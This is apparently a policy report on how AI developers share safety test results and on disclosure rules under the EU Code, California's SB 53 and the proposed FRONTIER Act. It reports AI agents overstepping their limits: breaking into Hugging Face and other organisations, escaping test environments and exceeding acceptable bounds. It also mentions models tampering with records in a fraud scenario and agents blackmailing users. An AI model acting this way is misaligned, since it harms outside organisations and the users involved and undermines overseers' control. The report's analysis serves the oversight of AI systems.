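The main industry channel for sharing safety findings is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and worrying new capabilities. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba, which had the lowest scores in the Index, weren't members and so had no right to this information.

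In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer but gave more false answers.

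When rival developers test each other's models, they can find problems that a company's own tests miss, because each uses methods the other didn't design. A rival also has less reason than the developer to avoid looking for problems. It may have reason to exaggerate its findings, but the developer can repeat the test on its own model, which should limit exaggeration.

Other testing programmes produce findings that later developers never see. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $35,000 for a new method that reliably defeats its safeguards against biological weapons, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in a similar programme for GPT-5.5. Both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Keeping a working attack secret makes sense, but another developer may then have to pay someone to find the same weakness again.

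### Did one disclosure lead to the next?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By the end of September, Google and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate.

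It is tempting to conclude that each disclosure prompted the next company to look. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that the Hugging Face attack "sparked a wave of admissions". But the order of the announcements shows only when companies spoke, which may be long after they started looking. At least three explanations fit:

- Google and Meta read about the other companies' failures, searched their own records and found similar ones.
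- They already knew, and an admission became less damaging once their rivals had made one.
- Their models became capable of escaping at about the same time, and ordinary monitoring caught them.

Only the first would show that a finding made other developers test more. Dated statements of when and why each company began its review would help to distinguish the three. Without them, the case is weak evidence that disclosure causes later developers to test more.

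Four companies that train their models separately all had the same general kind of failure, which is better evidence that failure modes carry over between models. Checking for it can take little work, since a company may need only to search its existing logs, but the number of incidents could still make it a large job. Fladgate cites a report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds.

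Some of the harm in these incidents came from the tests themselves, which the earlier model of testing did not account for. If every developer has to learn separately how to contain a model that is being tested for hacking skills, outsiders will suffer some of the harm from their mistakes. Sharing containment methods avoids that harm and gives away little that would help a rival win customers, so it should be among the easier kinds of sharing to agree on.

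### New promises of testing and sharing

After the incidents, several companies agreed to let outsiders examine more of their work. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, these evaluators can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. Outside testers usually had much less access before. OpenAI says reports will follow, and published reports would let later developers use some of what the evaluators learn.

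Other promises cover more companies but ask for less. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings, but nobody has explained how to enforce these promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Mistral signed even though it had reported no tests for any of the five dangers in the table. Google and Meta hadn't signed.

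OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed testing each other's models regularly. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement that was under negotiation in September. Each company could test the other's commercial models through the same kind of connection customers use, and neither could keep the other's data. The companies do not appear to have signed a deal by December 2026.

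As reported, the deal would cover models already on sale, so testing would reveal some failures only after customers had encountered them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that competitors test one another's models before release. That would be more useful for safety, but it would also show each company what its rivals were about to sell.

The most ambitious plan is a standards body that would set common rules for companies building the most advanced models. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

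李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the AI safety organization planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their existing promises, and approve auditors. Its planners hadn't settled whether it should also run tests itself or leave them to CAISI.

The plan leaves out many of the developers most likely to be followers. Meta and many makers of open-weight models aren't expected to be covered at first, though they could be later if their models became capable enough. The group could therefore set minimum safety standards for the leaders while followers remained free to ignore them. Some people in the industry also fear that the leaders would write standards that keep competitors out. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes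 Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It doesn't appear to have started work by December.

### Other reasons why followers may test less

The four companies that reported no tests for the five dangers may be relying on the leaders' work, but they don't seem to be reusing it carefully. Results carry over poorly between models, so a later developer that used the leaders' findings sensibly would skip some tests and still run others. Reporting no tests at all is more consistent with not looking for these dangers, or not publishing the findings.

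Each of the other likely explanations fits some companies better than others. A small budget could explain why a young company does little testing, but not why Alibaba Cloud does, since it belongs to one of China's largest technology groups. Weaker legal duties could explain some of the gap for Chinese developers, but Mistral is based in the European Union and has the lowest score. A different view of the risk seems to matter at Mistral, whose leaders consistently play down extreme dangers, according to the Index. It may also matter at Meta, where reviewers noticed a change of attitude after new managers took over.

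Better records could separate these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Reason for testing less | What detailed records would show |
|---|---|
| Relying on leaders' findings | Testing falls after a leader publishes, mainly for the dangers that the leader covered |
| Smaller budget | Testing is low for most dangers and rises when the company raises money |
| Weaker legal duties | The company tests more when stricter rules apply to it |
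| Lower estimate of the risk | Testing stays low when money is plentiful, and the company's own forecasts before release put the danger low |

This would require dated figures for what each company spent on tests, broken down by type of danger. Hodgson could measure how oil companies reacted to their neighbours because drilling records showed who had drilled each well and when. AI developers publish test results but seldom say when they began a test or what it cost.

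Spending records alone wouldn't show that a follower under-invests. Someone would also have to run the skipped tests on the follower's model and compare the harm they could prevent with their cost. Outsiders can already run such tests on open-weight models, as they did with the fraud scenario on DeepSeek V4. Comparing harm with cost is harder, because 20 staged runs don't show how much damage the same behavior would do in real companies.

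## Disclosure and sharing rules for AI developers

Pesticide, chemical and medicine laws require tests before sale and then let later firms use the results. The newer rules for AI developers require less. None of those described here makes a developer give its safety findings to a rival, though some make it publish summaries that rivals can read. The table compares the European Union's code for the most advanced models, California's law and the main bill before the US Congress.

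| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | In force since January 2026 | In committee in September 2026 |
| What developers must find out | Four named risks and any others they identify | What their own published framework promises | The same, but with federal minimum requirements for frameworks |
| What they must publish | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each model | Framework, and a report on each new model |
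| What they must tell officials | Full test results and serious incidents | Risks from internal use, and critical incidents | Critical incidents; assessors also report on the largest developers |
| Whether a follower can rely on a leader's tests | Only if it knows the leader's model almost as well as its own | The law sets no tests that it could waive | Left to regulators and assessors |

### The EU's exception for similar models

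The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause serious, large-scale harm. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

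Before release, a company following the Code must assess whether its model could help people make weapons of mass destruction, escape human control, enable large cyber-attacks or manipulate people on a large scale. It must run up-to-date tests, including open-ended ones that look for unexpected behavior, and normally have independent outsiders run their own. Requiring open-ended tests partly answers the objection that regulators can require tests only for dangers they have already thought of, although it will be hard to prove that a company didn't look hard enough.

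A safety problem found by a leading developer can also give later developers a legal reason to test more. When a company lists its model's risks, it must consider incidents and near misses involving similar models. Such an incident can also oblige it to update an assessment it has already finished. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company with a similar agent might have had to reassess it.

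The Code also lets a company do less if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, and all of these conditions must hold:

- The reference model has passed a full assessment and the EU's AI Office has the report, or the model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.
- The company knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
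- Nothing else suggests that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
- The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A company that meets these conditions can skip the independent outside tests for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report. It must still run its own tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

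Few rivals could meet the second condition. The Code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models. For another developer's model, it presumes this only if the company has everything needed to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic and OpenAI don't give rivals the parameters of their leading models. A rival could still argue that it knows enough from other sources, but it would have to allow a wide safety margin for what it didn't know.

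Open-weight models come closer, because anyone can download the parameters. A rival might still lack the training data or details of the safeguards. A company that adapts a downloaded model has a better chance of qualifying than one that builds its own, but it must show that its changes haven't weakened the safety training.

The exception therefore mainly helps companies that release several related models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

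Even related models can behave differently. In the fraud scenario described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with records about twice as often as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. That scenario isn't part of the Code, but it suggests that a model that scores lower on tests of ability won't necessarily behave better. The Code's last condition covers differences in behavior only if the company knows about them, and a company that has skipped outside tests is less likely to know.

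One mistaken assessment can also affect several models. If a reference model loses its status, a company that relied on it has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The EU's chemicals law has the same weakness, because many firms may depend on one study.

The strict conditions prevent a follower from assuming that a leader's favorable safety result applies to its own model, but they also rule out some sensible savings. Suppose a leader has shown in an expensive trial with volunteers that a model of a certain ability gives little help with a dangerous laboratory task. A follower with a weaker model might reasonably rely on that finding without knowing the leader's parameters. A rule could accept particular findings when there is evidence that they apply to the follower's model. This could save the follower the cost of repeating the trial while still requiring other outside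 tests.

### California and other states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

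The law requires a company to write a framework explaining how it approaches testing, outside evaluation and safeguards, and to follow it, but doesn't specify any tests. For each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. If it makes a major change to its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days.

This makes the voluntary promises described in the previous section enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that expects embarrassing results can write a framework with fewer tests. The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties, so damage to a company's reputation may matter more.

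SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could make a leading developer's warnings more believable, since a company that exaggerated a danger to slow its rivals would be breaking the law. It doesn't solve selective reporting, because a company can mislead with results that are all true.

California's law requires less of developers below its revenue threshold. They must publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and don't have to summarise any risk assessments. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and the state might then need another law.

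Other states are adding their own rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois had passed SB 315, a bill on the safety of frontier models, by June 2026.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the leading federal proposal. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September. As of August, the only bill on Steptoe's (2026) selective list of federal AI bills to have become law was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

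The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 but would do more to make companies test. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and an outside auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its framework. These duties would apply to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

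Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment by a licensed organisation. The assessor would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The assessor would count harm to everyone, whereas a company deciding for itself may count only the harm it would have to pay for. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give it good reason to use what it learned from one client when assessing others, as far as confidentiality allowed.

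Later developers would face lighter rules under the bill. One supporter, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill focuses on the handful of companies with the most powerful models. But the Foundation for American Innovation points out that all frontier developers, whatever their size, would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents.

The two American texts define those incidents differently. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would usually not count unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act does not require death or injury, so it would probably cover such a break-in. The EU Code requires a first report on a serious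 cyber-attack within five days after the company learns that its model was involved.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says that violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and that states could no longer impose new substantive duties on developers to address catastrophic risk. Replacing state rules would reduce safety if the federal rules were weaker or officials enforced them poorly.

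Other proposals concern testing before release. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful developers to submit their models for government testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are preparing a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce require safety tests, according to the trade site Infocom.

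### When sharing could break competition law

Companies that want to share more than these rules require also have to consider antitrust law. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that the antitrust risk of an agreement depends on its details. Exchanging a method for detecting deception leaves each company free to set its own prices and release dates, so it should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to pause development when a model shows dangerous abilities is much riskier, because a court could see it as a plan to restrict output. Information about unreleased models is also sensitive, since a warning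 about a failed test may reveal when a rival plans to launch. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025.

Safety and competition sometimes do conflict. In Gan's model, the race is safer at the pace the laboratories would choose together, but antitrust law is normally meant to stop rivals from choosing their output together.

In December 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew guidelines describing the kinds of cooperation between companies that were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In March 2026, Felstead was still urging the agencies to issue new guidelines that covered AI safety. A company can ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan, but Felstead considers this more burdensome than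 following guidelines.

Congress could also change the law in two ways that Felstead proposes:

- An existing law on joint research guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so Congress could add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses linked to a specific danger.
- A 2015 law exempted the sharing of information about cyber-attacks from antitrust law. Congress could do the same for information about dangerous AI models.

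The case for an exemption is that even a small legal risk can prevent useful sharing. Suppose a finding would save other companies' customers $50 million in damage, but sharing it would earn the leader $1 million in goodwill. A 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $40 million would be enough to stop the leader from sharing, because the expected cost of $2 million exceeds the leader's gain.

AI companies disagree about whether they need a legal exemption to cooperate on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government to consider one. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that none was necessary and that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Infocom reports. Their cooperation shows that the legal risk doesn't prevent all joint work, but they might still be unwilling to share sensitive findings or agree to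 a pause without protection.

### Who would write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them stay ahead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so Gomez has an interest in the matter, as do they. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. This shows that a leading company can influence a law while legislators are still drafting it, though it isn't evidence that the proposal is bad.

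Gomez's objection is stronger against common standards than against sharing. A follower gains when the leaders tell it about their models' failures, but it can lose if they write a standard that only they can easily meet. The cost of the tests isn't always the main problem. If the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act cost $2 million, a company at the bill's lower threshold would pay $6 million over three years, which is 12% of its revenue but only 0.6% of what it had spent on AI development. A standard built around one company's methods could be a greater obstacle, because a rival might have to redesign its product to comply.

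An exemption could avoid much of this danger by covering only the exchange of failure modes, test methods and fixes. It should leave out prices, release dates and agreements about how much each company tests. Leaders whose results are of little use to one another might agree to test less, as firms that set research budgets jointly do in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when spillovers are small. If the companies also want common standards, a public body should approve them and followers should have a say.

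### When publishing findings helps attackers

Publishing a safety failure can help people who want to cause harm as well as developers who want to prevent it. The danger depends on the finding. A report that agents sometimes blackmail their users is of little use to an attacker, but the exact prompt that gets a model to explain how to produce a weapon could be useful immediately.

Suppose a researcher finds wording of this kind that works on several companies' models. Attackers have a 10% chance of finding it themselves each month, and developers need a month to fix their models once they know about it.

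- If the researcher publishes immediately, attackers can use the wording for a month.
- If the researcher tells the developers privately and publishes a month later, there is a 10% chance that attackers find it before the repair.
- If the researcher tells nobody, there is a 72% chance that attackers find it within a year, while the models are still unprotected.

A short delay is therefore much safer than immediate publication or permanent secrecy, provided every affected developer gets the warning. Delay works less well for open-weight models, because a fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

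The EU Code contains a similar compromise. When independent evaluators find a problem after release, the developer can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by three months, about twice the usual maximum delay. Most followers could therefore still learn of the problem before releasing a comparable model.

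California relies more on redaction. Companies can remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cyber-security or public safety, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the full version for five years. Incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests. The American bill has a similar exemption for assessors' reports, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). These protections make it safer for companies to be frank with officials, but later developers learn nothing from the withheld information unless officials pass on a usable warning.

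A trusted body could collect findings and decide who needs them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving governments the widest access. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how companies train their models. Kolt and colleagues admit that these two kinds of information overlap, because a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable.

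Under their plan, only developers that contribute information would receive any. This would discourage free-riding, but it could also keep warnings from the developers that do the least testing, whose customers may most need protection. Sharing test methods only with contributors but sending urgent warnings to every affected developer would keep most of the incentive to contribute without that risk.

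The EU already has a possible channel for such warnings. When companies that follow the Code identify their models' risks, they must take account of relevant information that the AI Office sends them. The AI Office could learn of a failure from one company and alert the others without publishing the details. The Code doesn't require the Office to do this, and the Office would need staff who could quickly recognise which other models were likely to have the same fault.

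### Which rules would change testing most?

| Rule | Where it exists | Likely effect on the leader | Likely effect on followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | EU Code; proposed US laws on testing before release | Tests even when bad results could hurt sales | Can't replace required tests by waiting, but may release later |
| Permission to rely on earlier tests | EU Code, mainly for a company's own models | Saves outside tests on related models | Little change unless they can get the leader's parameters |
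| Duty to disclose | SB 53; EU Code; FRONTIER Act | May avoid optional tests that could produce bad news | Learn what to look for, but often not how to test for it |
| Duty to share with rivals | None of these rules | Would test less if sharing lost it business and nobody paid it | Would save the most repeated work, but might wait for findings |

A duty to test probably improves safety the most because it applies whether or not a company expects favorable results. In the earlier illustration, most of the saving came from the safety floor and the rest from letting the follower reuse the leader's tests, so a duty to test should probably come with permission to reuse them. Followers with no duty to test can already skip tests without permission.

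Disclosure is more useful when companies can't choose which dangers to test for. The EU Code comes closest to removing that choice, although the public sees only summaries. SB 53 lets each company decide what to test, so its disclosure rules may discourage companies from running the tests most likely to produce bad news. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could reduce that problem if they named specific dangers and set a standard for the tests, instead of only requiring each company to describe its approach.
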